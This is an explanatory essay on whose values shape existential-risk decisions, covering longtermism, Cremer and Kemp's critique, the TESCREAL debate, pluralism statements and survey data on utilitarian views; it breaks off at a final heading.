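# Whose values should shape the long-run future? Representation and disagreement in existential-risk decisions

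## What are existential-risk decisions, and where do values enter them?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of what humanity's future could be worth. A nuclear war that killed everyone would bring such a loss, and so might a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Since the early 2000s, researchers in a small field called existential risk studies have tried to identify and estimate these risks and find ways to reduce them, and some of them advise governments and companies. Their advice depends partly on facts, such as how easily someone could build a lethal virus, and partly on a judgement about which futures are good. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about which futures are good, and they will then often favour different actions.

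### Extinction, catastrophe and collapse

An existential catastrophe is what happens if an existential risk comes true. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) names three forms it could take: extinction, a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out.

Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk and covers only the possibility that no humans survive. An asteroid 10 to 15 kilometres across, like the one that struck 65 million years ago, could cause human extinction. Because people either survive or they don't, a researcher can estimate the odds of extinction without judging which futures are good, but estimating the odds of a "dystopia" requires that judgment.

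A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that kills a very large share of the world's population, often set at 10% or more, but that humanity might survive and recover from. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that most definitions include the Black Death. They also complain that journalists keep confusing the categories. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the media have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

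### The moral views in play

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its best-known advocate, the philosopher William MacAskill, defined it in nearly those words in the Publishers Weekly interview *Future People Count* (2022). It differs from ordinary foresight in its time scale. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) explains that climate policy usually looks decades or a century ahead, while longtermists ask whether effects thousands or even millions of years away should change what we do now. Strong longtermism goes further, holding that effects on the far future matter most in many important decisions. It implies that a government with money to spend should look first at what the spending does more than a century from now.

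Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so adding happy lives makes the world better. If two worlds have equally happy inhabitants but one has twice as many, a total utilitarian prefers the more populous world. Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable to use technology to move beyond present human biological limits, for instance by halting ageing or copying a mind into a computer.

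Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, supplies much of the field's staff and money. Ord helped to start it, and founded a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. One of the movement's basic premises is a value judgement. Under a definition by MacAskill, which Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* quotes, members aim to maximise the good, "tentatively understanding 'the good' in impartial welfarist terms". This means judging outcomes by how well lives go, and counting everyone's welfare equally. Someone who thinks that justice or the natural world matters apart from anyone's welfare would define the good differently.

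Cremer and Kemp object to the combination of total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism, which they call the techno-utopian approach and regard as dominant in the field but rare outside it. Someone can easily hold one of these views without the others. For example, a transhumanist may care only about living longer, and a longtermist may not want enhanced descendants.

### How the field took shape

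The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the field's first standard definition. An existential risk, wrote Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, is one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four classes:

- Bangs are sudden extinctions.
- In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity".
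- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

Bangs are the only category that can be judged bad without a theory of what a good future is, and Bostrom noted that even this judgment assumes being alive is not worse than not existing. One of the crunches is a world government, perhaps under a religious or ecological movement, that is stable enough to stop technological progress permanently. Many supporters of such a movement would presumably call that outcome a success.

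Bostrom wrote, "Unless we know what is 'desirable', we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks," but he left open what is desirable. In one of his examples, a desirable posthuman world is one that includes as many as possible of the people now alive. Even a smooth transition eighty years from now would then count as a major existential risk, because almost all of those people would have died before it came.

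Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argued that total utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. His "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) revised the definition of existential risk to refer to "desirable future development". Its list of existential risks included a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, meaning roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

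The ideas reached a wide public through Ord's *The Precipice* in 2020 and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. According to Bykvist's review, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill built the case on three modest-sounding claims: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can improve their lives. Ord dropped technological maturity from the definition and referred only to humanity's "potential". He proposed settling what that potential is in a Long Reflection, a period after the main risks are under control when humanity considers what future it wants. But a review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* argues that some of the ethical questions cannot wait, because they bear on which risks to reduce first.

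### Four kinds of decision

Researchers and funders must first choose which risks to work on. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are about one in ten for existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. These estimates give an order of priority only for someone whose main concern is the loss of humanity's whole potential. Ord thinks climate change is much more likely to cause a catastrophe that humanity survives than an existential one, so someone concerned mainly with deaths this century could accept all his estimates and still give climate change a higher priority.

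The same issue arises more sharply in decisions about how to spend money. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) imagine a society deciding how to spend its resources, and use malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, as a benchmark. At that rate, a billion dollars saves 250,000 people. If humanity could last about a million years on Earth, as a typical mammal species might, with ten billion lives in each century, there would be 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) future lives. If extinction would prevent all of those lives, a billion dollars spent on preventing extinction saves more lives on average than bednets do, provided it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in 400 million (250,000 divided by 10¹⁴).

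This simple calculation depends almost entirely on counting a life that never begins as a loss as great as a death. Greaves and MacAskill argue that strong longtermism also holds under several other moral assumptions, but Cremer and Kemp find the case for it outside utilitarianism weak so far.

Other decisions are about whether to build a technology, delay it or ban it. Cremer and Kemp criticize *The Precipice* for naming AI as the largest risk and then recommending research on making it safe instead of delaying or stopping it. People may disagree about which option is the cautious one. Transhumanists think slowing technology down endangers the future that makes survival worthwhile, while other people think speeding it up is dangerous.

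The last kind concerns liberty. Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that some future invention could make mass destruction so easy that ordinary policing would fail. Cremer and Kemp read the paper as an argument for ubiquitous surveillance, and warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. This is a response risk, the danger that a measure against a risk itself causes harm. Better estimates would help, but deciding how much risk of tyranny to accept for a given reduction in extinction risk would still require a value judgment.

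### Three futures

A worked example shows how far values alone can move a decision. Take three futures and hold the facts about each of them fixed.

In the first scenario, a pandemic kills every human within the next hundred years and leaves most other species alive. In the second, people soon build a stable and fair society on a healthy Earth, and it lasts a billion years without much new technology. In the third, life goes on much as it does now for three centuries. Then our descendants, most of them digital minds, spread across the Milky Way, turning planets, including Earth, into computing hardware.

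| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Space-faring civilisation | Stable Earth | Extinction |
| Someone who cares mainly for people now alive | Stable Earth | Space-faring civilisation | Extinction |
| Someone who values stewardship of the Earth | Stable Earth | Extinction | Space-faring civilisation |

If future lives are happy, a total utilitarian compares futures by how many lives they contain. At ten billion lives a century, the stable Earth would hold 10¹⁷ over a billion years. For a Milky Way civilisation with digital life, Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 10⁴⁵. By this count, the stable Earth is about ten million times better than extinction, but it contains only one part in 10²⁸ of the lives in the space-faring future. A billion good years can therefore fall in the same class as extinction under Bostrom's definition. Cremer and Kemp think most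 people would find it strange to equate the two. The total utilitarian doesn't strictly equate them, but holds that both lose almost all the value of the space-faring future.

For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, nearly all of that is irrelevant. They will be dead before the first starship leaves. The pandemic would kill many of them, and the stable Earth would give them some years in a fairer society, so it comes first. The steward agrees about first place for a different reason, and then ranks extinction above the space-faring future because forests and oceans survive the one and not the other. (A steward who thinks the Earth needs human caretakers might not.)

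Suppose a new technology offers an even chance of the space-faring future or extinction, and a permanent ban on it would secure the stable Earth. The steward and the friend of the living want the ban because they consider either outcome of the gamble worse than the stable Earth. The total utilitarian judges by average results and wants to build the technology, even if the chance of success were one in a trillion trillion. Many people will take that as a reason to distrust the method. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on a controversial treatment of very small probabilities.

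A change in the facts can lead people to switch sides on an existential-risk decision while keeping the same values. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for existing people if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, soon brought medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. The average person now has about 40 years left, and with such medicine would have about 1,400. If launching superintelligence carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Someone who opposed the launch to protect people alive today would then have reason to support it.

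The two also differ on timing. Considering only people now alive, with about 170,000 dying every day, Bostrom finds that waiting for safer AI is usually worth a delay of a few years at most. By his account, his 2003 paper showed that when all possible future generations count, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the new focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Bostrom offers this focus as one perspective among several and leaves the future-generations perspective for later work, so the two papers don't contradict each other, though they give nearly opposite advice from different moral starting points.

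### Correct, common and authorised values

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong objected that the analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and has a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. These features make the analogy useful for separating three questions that arguments about existential risk tend to treat as one.

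Whether the operation is best for the patient is a question about what is right. The equivalent question here is whether, say, total utilitarianism or an ethic of stewardship is correct, and counting how many people hold each view cannot answer it. Cremer and Kemp, who object to unrepresentative values more strongly than most, accept that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong.

Surveys can estimate how many patients would choose the operation. But a surgeon might learn that nine in ten would accept and still not know whether accepting would be wise.

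Whether a surgeon may operate on a patient is a question of authority, and the patient's consent usually settles it, even when the surgeon knows better. No single person's consent can settle an existential-risk decision, because a launch or a ban affects people who would have agreed to it, people who would have refused, and people not yet born.

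## What is the charge against the field's founding vision of the future?

The best-known criticism of the values behind existential risk studies came from two people who worked in the field. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), released *Democratising Risk* as a preprint in 2021. They revised it as a book chapter in 2024 and left the opening sections almost unchanged. Both think the subject deserves study. Cremer has described them both as longtermists, though probably not the techno-utopian kind.

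Their argument has four premises:

1. One approach, which combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism, dominates existential risk studies.
2. Few of the world's people share it.
3. It affects which risks researchers take seriously and which remedies they recommend.
4. Everyone has to live with those remedies, and nobody knows for certain which moral view is right.

They conclude that the field should stop relying on this approach and let ordinary citizens help judge its recommendations. They argue that it is dangerous to base decisions affecting everyone on one contested moral view. They don't try to refute the approach, because they concede that a rare view may still be true.

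### How the three views fit together

In Cremer and Kemp's account, transhumanism describes who will live in the hoped-for future: modified humans, cyborgs or digital minds, with longer and richer lives than ours. Total utilitarianism judges that future by adding up well-being. It treats people as "containers" of well-being, so it makes no difference who exists as long as the total is high. Under strong longtermism, the enormous total then creates a duty for people acting today. Bostrom drew the practical consequence in 2013, writing that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value (value multiplied by probability) than saving a billion lives.

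The argument depends mostly on total utilitarianism. A total utilitarian who rejects transhumanism could still count 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth alone, by a low estimate that Cremer and Kemp quote. But the size of that number matters only if we accept total utilitarianism or some other view on which it is a loss if a happy life never begins.

Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that no single author has to match, just as we can speak of capitalism even though capitalist countries differ. This answers the complaint that hardly anyone in the field accepts all of it. It also makes the approach hard to measure, because they never say how many of its elements a book or a researcher must share to count as an example.

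### Does the approach dominate the field?

Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers, which contain the standard definitions of existential risk, had 1,046 citations between them when Cremer and Kemp checked Google Scholar in May 2021. A 2018 paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas, one of the few to propose another way of thinking about these risks, had 24. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and much of the gap exists because Bostrom's papers are older and there are two of them. His averaged about 39 citations per paper per year since publication and the 2018 paper about eight, which is a ratio of about five to one rather than more than forty to one. Researchers also cite work they disagree with, as Cremer and Kemp do here.

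They find the same vision in nearly every widely read book on existential risk, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future*. They also find it among funders. In their view, it is strongly echoed in the "Most Important Century" essay series by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The charge is harder to make against Ord's book than against the others, because Ord removed technological maturity from the definition of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp argue that the book's last chapter still describes humanity's potential mainly as transhumanist expansion into space. They also point out that Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe. Someone who mainly values virtue, freedom or equality, they note, might not.

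All this is good evidence that Bostrom's vision set the terms in which the field presented itself to the public up to 2021. It is weaker evidence of what most researchers in the field believed, which only a survey could establish.

### How do they know that few people share it?

Cremer and Kemp infer that the whole approach is rare because its parts are rare. In one survey, for example, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. A combination of views can't be more common than its least common part, so the inference is sound if even one part is rare. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and say only that the combination is "likely" a rare view.

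How rare this vision looks depends on how strictly one defines it. Few people would call a peaceful billion years on Earth an existential catastrophe, but many may well want to cure ageing or leave a good world to their great-grandchildren. People can also support a programme against engineered pandemics without holding any of the three views. The objection that few people share the vision is therefore strongest against decisions that only all three views together would justify.

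### Why would a rare view be dangerous?

Cremer and Kemp say existential risk studies fits the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite, which is a group with decision-making power whose members a random draw from the population would be unlikely to pick. They point out that some of the field's scholars already advise governments, in answer to the objection that scholars only write papers. They add that the field's definitions contain hidden moral assumptions, and that fear of extinction could become an excuse for surveillance and emergency powers.

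Their most concrete example of values limiting the options is technology. By the field's own estimates, nearly all the risk in the coming centuries comes from human activity, much of it from new inventions. That would seem to give its leading writers a reason to ask how to stop the most dangerous ones. But Bostrom's definition counts a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential catastrophe. He accepted this consequence in the first paper on the subject, in 2002: "Without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil."

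Bostrom and others instead recommend "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could rank inventions by danger decades before they exist. They also doubt that adjusting the pace of many linked technologies across the world is easier than banning a few. They cite weather modification as a precedent for bans. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and a 1976 treaty against such methods seems to have curtailed further research. That shows a ban can work, but weather weapons never had an industry behind them like the one now building AI.

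Ord's separate argument against a halt is that giving up further technology would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks" such as asteroids. Cremer and Kemp say they have seen no convincing analysis that present technology couldn't protect us. They cite a best guess that the risk of extinction from natural hazards is between zero and 0.05% per century. Even at the top of that range, the average wait for such an extinction would be 200,000 years. Ord may well be right about the very long run, but on these figures humanity could pause for centuries with little risk of extinction from natural hazards.

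### The four recommendations

Cremer and Kemp end with four proposals:

1. Researchers should study how likely extinction is separately from the ethics of extinction and the ethics of different kinds of society.
2. They should state the moral and factual assumptions behind their risk analyses.
3. They should adopt newer methods of risk assessment from climate science and disaster research. These look at how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond, as well as at the hazard itself. A moderate volcanic eruption, for instance, could be catastrophic if it hit infrastructure that much of the world depends on.
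4. The field should recruit people who think differently, and put its policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies and a wider public.

The authors call the fourth the most important. It is also the only one that relies on the claim that the techno-utopian approach is rare. Even if every person on Earth were a total utilitarian, it would still make sense to state one's assumptions and use good methods. The authors also support the fourth with an argument that doesn't depend on rarity, which is that diverse groups of decision-makers tend to judge better than narrow ones.

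### How the field responded

The preprint was the 28th version. About twenty people had reviewed drafts, roughly half of them chosen as likely sceptics. When it came out, Cremer wrote publicly that both authors had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the work. Some reviewers had told them that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist, or at least didn't dominate. According to Cremer, the same people, often senior scholars, then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders who shared the approach. Cremer named none of them and did not know whether their fear was justified.

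MacAskill replied publicly with regret and offered to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, or to find others who would. The head of EA Funds, a grant-making body within the movement, also expressed interest in paying for critiques. Another grant-maker promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions. These replies are compatible with Cremer's account, because researchers who depend on a few donors may avoid offending them even when the donors would not have minded. We also can't tell from a public promise what would have happened in private.

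In her announcement, Cremer went further than the paper and called for breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers and making funding decisions transparent. One commenter, who went through the list item by item, asked how anyone would break up a private foundation.

Many readers objected to the paper itself. One of the most detailed critics thought it tried to do too much at once and often asserted that a case against the approach existed, with a citation or two, without making that case. The critic singled out the passage on differential technological development, which calls its advantages over a ban unclear without giving the arguments for it. Cremer answered that a useful critique had to be broad because the problems are connected. She said the paper was meant to expose unanswered questions and hidden assumptions, and that no one asks the field's own key texts to rebut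 every possible objection. The critic replied that exposing mistaken assumptions *is* arguing against a view. The critic seems right, at least about the passage on technology, because readers can't compare two policies if they have the case for only one.

Critics also complained that the authors had misread Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which argues for surveillance only if the hypothesis is true and discusses at length how despots could abuse such surveillance. Cremer replied that a paper's influence depends on how readers interpret it. Bostrom's paper appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and he repeated the idea for general audiences. Cremer's worry about the paper's effects is fair, but it doesn't make the description of Bostrom's argument accurate.

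A third group of objections concerned democracy. One reader pointed out that the scientists on the UN's climate panel are also unrepresentative of humanity and asked whether a citizens' assembly should replace them. The paper's distinction between studying risks and judging remedies mostly answers this, since citizens can decide which climate policies they will accept without writing the climate models. But the paper also argues that a more diverse field would make more accurate predictions, which blurs the distinction.

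They have a weaker answer to the objection that they ignore how hard it is to include future generations. Every procedure in the chapter, from surveys to global assemblies, consults people alive now. A longtermist can reply that this leaves out nearly everyone the decision affects.

### The harsher charge of Gebru and Torres

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They discuss it at a public event transcribed in Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*. Torres says extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement and dates it to the early 1990s. Singularitarians expect an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses us, and modern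 cosmists want to settle and re-engineer the universe. "Rationalism" here means a community that trains itself to reason better, and has little to do with the older philosophical doctrine.

The acronym began as shorthand, because Gebru and Torres kept having to list the same affiliations while writing a paper on what drives companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the extropian movement, expected the singularity, helped found longtermism, and had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists.

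Their central claim is that this vision descends from eugenics. In the early twentieth century, Torres explains, eugenicists tried to improve populations by controlling who had children, and some went on to propose creating a species superior to humans. From the 1970s genetic engineering offered a way to change individuals directly, and modern transhumanism combined this method with the older aim. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, argues that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It also accuses the movement's leaders of using the language of safety to evade accountability while concentrating power. The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, adds the engineering argument that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety the way they can test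 a product with a specific use.

Gebru and Torres thus go well beyond Cremer and Kemp, who object to a set of ideas as unrepresentative and risky but say nothing about inherited prejudice. Readers have sometimes conflated the two critiques, partly because Torres worked with Kemp on an early draft of what became *Democratising Risk*. When this became known, some readers accused Cremer and Kemp of concealing Torres's involvement. Cremer said that the draft had needed major rewriting in tone and content, that they and Torres had parted over this, and that the published paper was a completely different one.

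Even if the historical claim is true, it shows little about the views people hold today. People often adopt ideas without sharing the purposes of those who first held them. A transhumanist who wants everyone to be free to refuse enhancement rejects the coercion of the early eugenicists, though Torres expects that such a programme would restrict freedom in practice. Showing that prejudice is widespread today requires evidence about living people. Torres's evidence includes a catalogue of offensive statements by individuals, which can show that such attitudes exist in these circles but not how common they are.

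### Shared premises and shared guilt

The main objection to the acronym is that it assigns shared guilt to people who disagree with each other. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with ties to effective altruism, first grants that these people share some assumptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. But both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

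But Brennan argues that Torres wrongly infers shared beliefs from shared premises. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and some work on preventing pandemics while giving a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Torres concedes part of this in the Truthdig discussion, saying that one can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian, but insists that utilitarianism has influenced all three. If so, we can learn little about one member of the bundle from evidence against another until someone shows what the two have in common.

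Brennan also argues that Torres and longtermists disagree mainly about facts, such as whether AI could cause extinction within thirty years, and hardly at all about philosophy. This goes too far, because people who agree on every probability can still want opposite things, as the example of the three futures showed. Agreement about AI would settle part of the dispute, but not the question of whose future to protect.

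James Hughes, who heads the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh have called the TESCREAL account a conspiracy theory that ignores the progressive wing of each philosophy it covers. They were still criticising the acronym in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). Torres still defends the account. In an interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres described TESCREAL as a "secular religion" with room for a "clash of eschatologies", or beliefs about how the world ends, and likened the disputes within it to family quarrels. This explains how bitter opponents can belong to one bundle, but it also protects the theory from counter-evidence. If even a fight over whether to build AGI at all is a family quarrel, it is hard to imagine a disagreement that would count against the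 grouping.

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence focuses on people now alive. This is relevant to both charges because it shows that the approach's founder, at least, does not always argue from all three pillars.

### Calls for pluralism from inside the field

Other researchers have since made some of Cremer and Kemp's demands in milder terms. The Future of Humanity Institute and CSER held a workshop on pluralism in May 2023, and 18 researchers signed a statement that August. *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman et al., 2023) acknowledges that the field lacks the diversity of methods and values it needs. The signatories include Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at Bostrom's institute, and Matthijs Maas, a co-author of the rival framework with 24 citations.

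They give a practical reason that does not depend on anyone's moral view. Evidence about unprecedented disasters is so sparse that several starting assumptions may be equally reasonable, so the field should hedge by working from more than one. They also want the power to support different approaches spread across the community, where a few funders now hold much of it. They accept that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities.

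Readers asked Futerman and colleagues how far the diversity should extend. One noted that homophobia is common in many of the non-Western societies whose perspectives the statement wants to include, and suspected that the statement was really a call for more left-wing views. A defender of the statement agreed that there had to be a limit and did not want to include racists or homophobes. The same person raised the harder case of people who believe that God will bring about the apocalypse, and asked why they should be left out. Futerman and colleagues set no rule for this. If the field mirrored the world's moral views, it would have to admit many that its members find abhorrent or absurd. To admit only reasonable views, it would need a standard of reasonableness, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

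The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group, has published its own statement supporting a pluralistic field and the consideration of a range of views. A statement that CSER (2024) released in March 2024 is more striking because of who signed it. Kemp did, and so did Ord, whose book Kemp had criticised, and Jaan Tallinn, the technology millionaire who co-founded the centre. Bostrom and MacAskill did not sign. The signatories recall that eminent academics once predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, and that others warned of human "degeneration", which led to campaigns that did terrible harm to people whom experts judged unfit to decide whether to have children. Gebru and Torres draw on the same history, but the signatories treat it as a warning to every expert.

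They conclude that "everyone must have a say in how society responds" to global threats. Kemp and Ord could both agree with that sentence, partly because it does not specify what having a say means. An opinion poll, a citizens' assembly whose advice a government could ignore, and a binding vote would all satisfy it.

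## How many people hold utilitarian or transhumanist views?

Cremer and Kemp infer that the techno-utopian approach is rare because its parts are rare, so their claim depends on the evidence about how common each part is. Most of that evidence comes from professional philosophers and from people who take online surveys, mainly in the United States. Consistent total utilitarians seem to be a small minority in both groups. But some of the approach's individual ideas are popular, including the view that an extra happy person makes the world better.

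### Consequentialism among philosophers

Cremer and Kemp report that 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism. The figure comes from the PhilPapers Survey of November 2009, in which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers put 30 questions to 931 colleagues from 99 departments in North America, Europe and Australasia. They repeated the survey in 2020 with 100 questions, inviting 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*).

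One question asked respondents which kind of moral theory they favoured. Besides consequentialism, the options were deontology, which holds that duties and rights can forbid an act even when it would have the best outcome, and virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. Of the 1,741 who answered, 30.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32.1% deontology and 37.0% virtue ethics. The total is close to 100% by coincidence, since some people chose more than one theory and others chose none of the three.

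Support for consequentialism fell slightly between 2009 and 2020 when Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments, counted only single answers and calculated percentages as they had in 2009. The headline figures, which rose from 23.6% to 30.6%, aren't directly comparable. The second survey covered many more departments and made it easier to endorse several theories at once. The 2009 percentages also counted people who skipped the question or didn't know the subject, which lowers every theory's share, while the 2020 headline figures left them out.

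| | 2009 survey | 2020, similar departments, same counting | 2020, everyone, single answers | 2020, everyone, several answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 19.7% | 32.1% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 21.4% | 30.6% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 25.0% | 37.0% |
| Other | 32.3% | 38.0% | 33.8% | 18.2% |

Among philosophers who answered both surveys, the share choosing consequentialism fell further, from 29.4% to 23.7%. "Other" answers in this group rose by five points, so some of these philosophers may have kept their views and used the new options for mixed answers.

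Cremer and Kemp's figure therefore still gives roughly the right picture. But none of these theories comes near a majority in the same survey, however one counts, so a critic could call any of them unrepresentative. That fits Cremer and Kemp's advice not to rely on a single moral view, but it gives no reason to distrust consequentialism more than its rivals.

### From consequentialism to total utilitarianism

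Consequentialists agree only that outcomes determine which acts are right. They can think that fairness or natural beauty makes an outcome better, or that a small and very happy population is better than a huge, moderately happy one. Total utilitarians have to reject these views. The 2020 survey can't show how many philosophers are total utilitarians, because none of its 100 questions dealt with sums of well-being.

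A smaller study gives a rough idea of how many consequentialists are utilitarians of any kind. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, questioned 81 people who studied or taught moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students. Thirty-six called themselves consequentialists of some sort, and 19 of those were utilitarians. If the same proportion held among Bourget and Chalmers's respondents, between 11% and 16% of philosophers would be utilitarians, and total utilitarians would be fewer still. This is only a guess, because Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from groups at both extremes, including Bostrom's institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism on one side and a conservative, Catholic-leaning field of bioethics on the other.

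Most philosophers in the 2020 survey also rejected the standard utilitarian answer to the footbridge case. In this case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. A utilitarian who takes the story at face value should push, but 22.0% of philosophers said one ought to and 56.0% said one ought not to. Since 532 respondents endorsed consequentialism and only 382 said one ought to push, at least 150 consequentialists didn't give the standard utilitarian answer.

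These answers also depend on the order of the cases more than one might expect from experts. Bourget and Chalmers compared people who saw the footbridge case first with people who first saw a milder case, in which you save five people by switching the trolley to a track where it kills one. Among those who refused to push, 33% also refused to switch when they saw the footbridge case first, compared with about 17% when they saw it second.

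### Utilitarian leanings in the public

Asking ordinary people whether they are utilitarians would not tell us much. Utilitarianism can sound like common sense in the abstract, but some of its implications are counter-intuitive, as Caviola and Greene point out in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*. People who endorse it in general terms don't tend to reject the principles that conflict with it, according to research that Kahane and colleagues cite.

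For this reason psychologists have mostly relied on cases like the footbridge, which they call sacrificial dilemmas. Kahane and colleagues argue that these dilemmas measure only one half of utilitarianism, the willingness to harm a few people to help many. They don't measure the other half, which is caring equally about everyone's welfare, however distant they are. Earlier studies had found that people with psychopathic traits are more willing to push the man, but we wouldn't expect those people to give their savings to strangers abroad. So researchers who used these dilemmas to survey every country would learn how many people tolerate this kind of harm, but little about how many are utilitarians.

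Kahane and colleagues therefore built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, that measures the two halves separately. They started with 94 statements, asked 11 moral philosophers with opposing views to judge them, and used the answers of 960 people recruited online to select the nine that worked best. Five measure impartial concern, for example by stating that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. The other four measure acceptance of "instrumental harm", such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. One of these says that political oppression should be used for a short period if nothing else can ensure people's well-being. Participants rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

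The average score was 3.58 in the sample of 960 and 3.50 in a second sample of 282, a little below the neutral midpoint of 4. About a quarter of participants scored above the midpoint (28% and 26%). Only 5% and 4% averaged 5 or more, the threshold Kahane and colleagues used to count someone as significantly utilitarian. Of the scale's two halves, more people reached 5 on impartial concern (16% in both samples) than on instrumental harm (9% and 5%).

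The cut-off at 5 is arbitrary, and the statements are demanding. Someone who would give away half their income might still reject a moral duty to sacrifice a leg. But people's behaviour gives little reason to think that the scale undercounts utilitarians. Kahane and colleagues note that the median charitable donation in Britain was £168 a year, while a tenth of a median salary, the share many effective altruists pledge, would be about £2,700.

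The scale's nine statements also leave out future people and population size, the part of total utilitarianism that matters most for existential risk. Someone could agree strongly with all nine and still see no loss in humanity having fewer descendants, so the 4% or 5% aren't necessarily total utilitarians.

More surprisingly, the two halves were barely related in the two public samples, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among the 81 moral philosophers, the correlation was 0.75. Most members of the public who feel strongly that we should help distant strangers are thus no more willing than average to harm innocent people for the greater good. More religious people tended to score higher on impartial concern, and people with more psychopathic traits tended to score higher on instrumental harm.

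The two halves of utilitarianism can lead people to opposite preferences on a real policy. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reports that people with high scores for impartial concern generally preferred not to rank patients for ventilators, while those with high scores for instrumental harm preferred to rank them. Both groups wanted to put public health ahead of other goals.

The charge that the techno-utopian approach is unrepresentative applies to both halves of utilitarianism, because the approach draws on both. Its advocates ask people to care equally about everyone, wherever and whenever they live, and critics fear that these advocates will accept surveillance or oppression to achieve their goals. The public seems more receptive to the first idea than to the second, and few people hold both.

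### Does an extra happy person make the world better?

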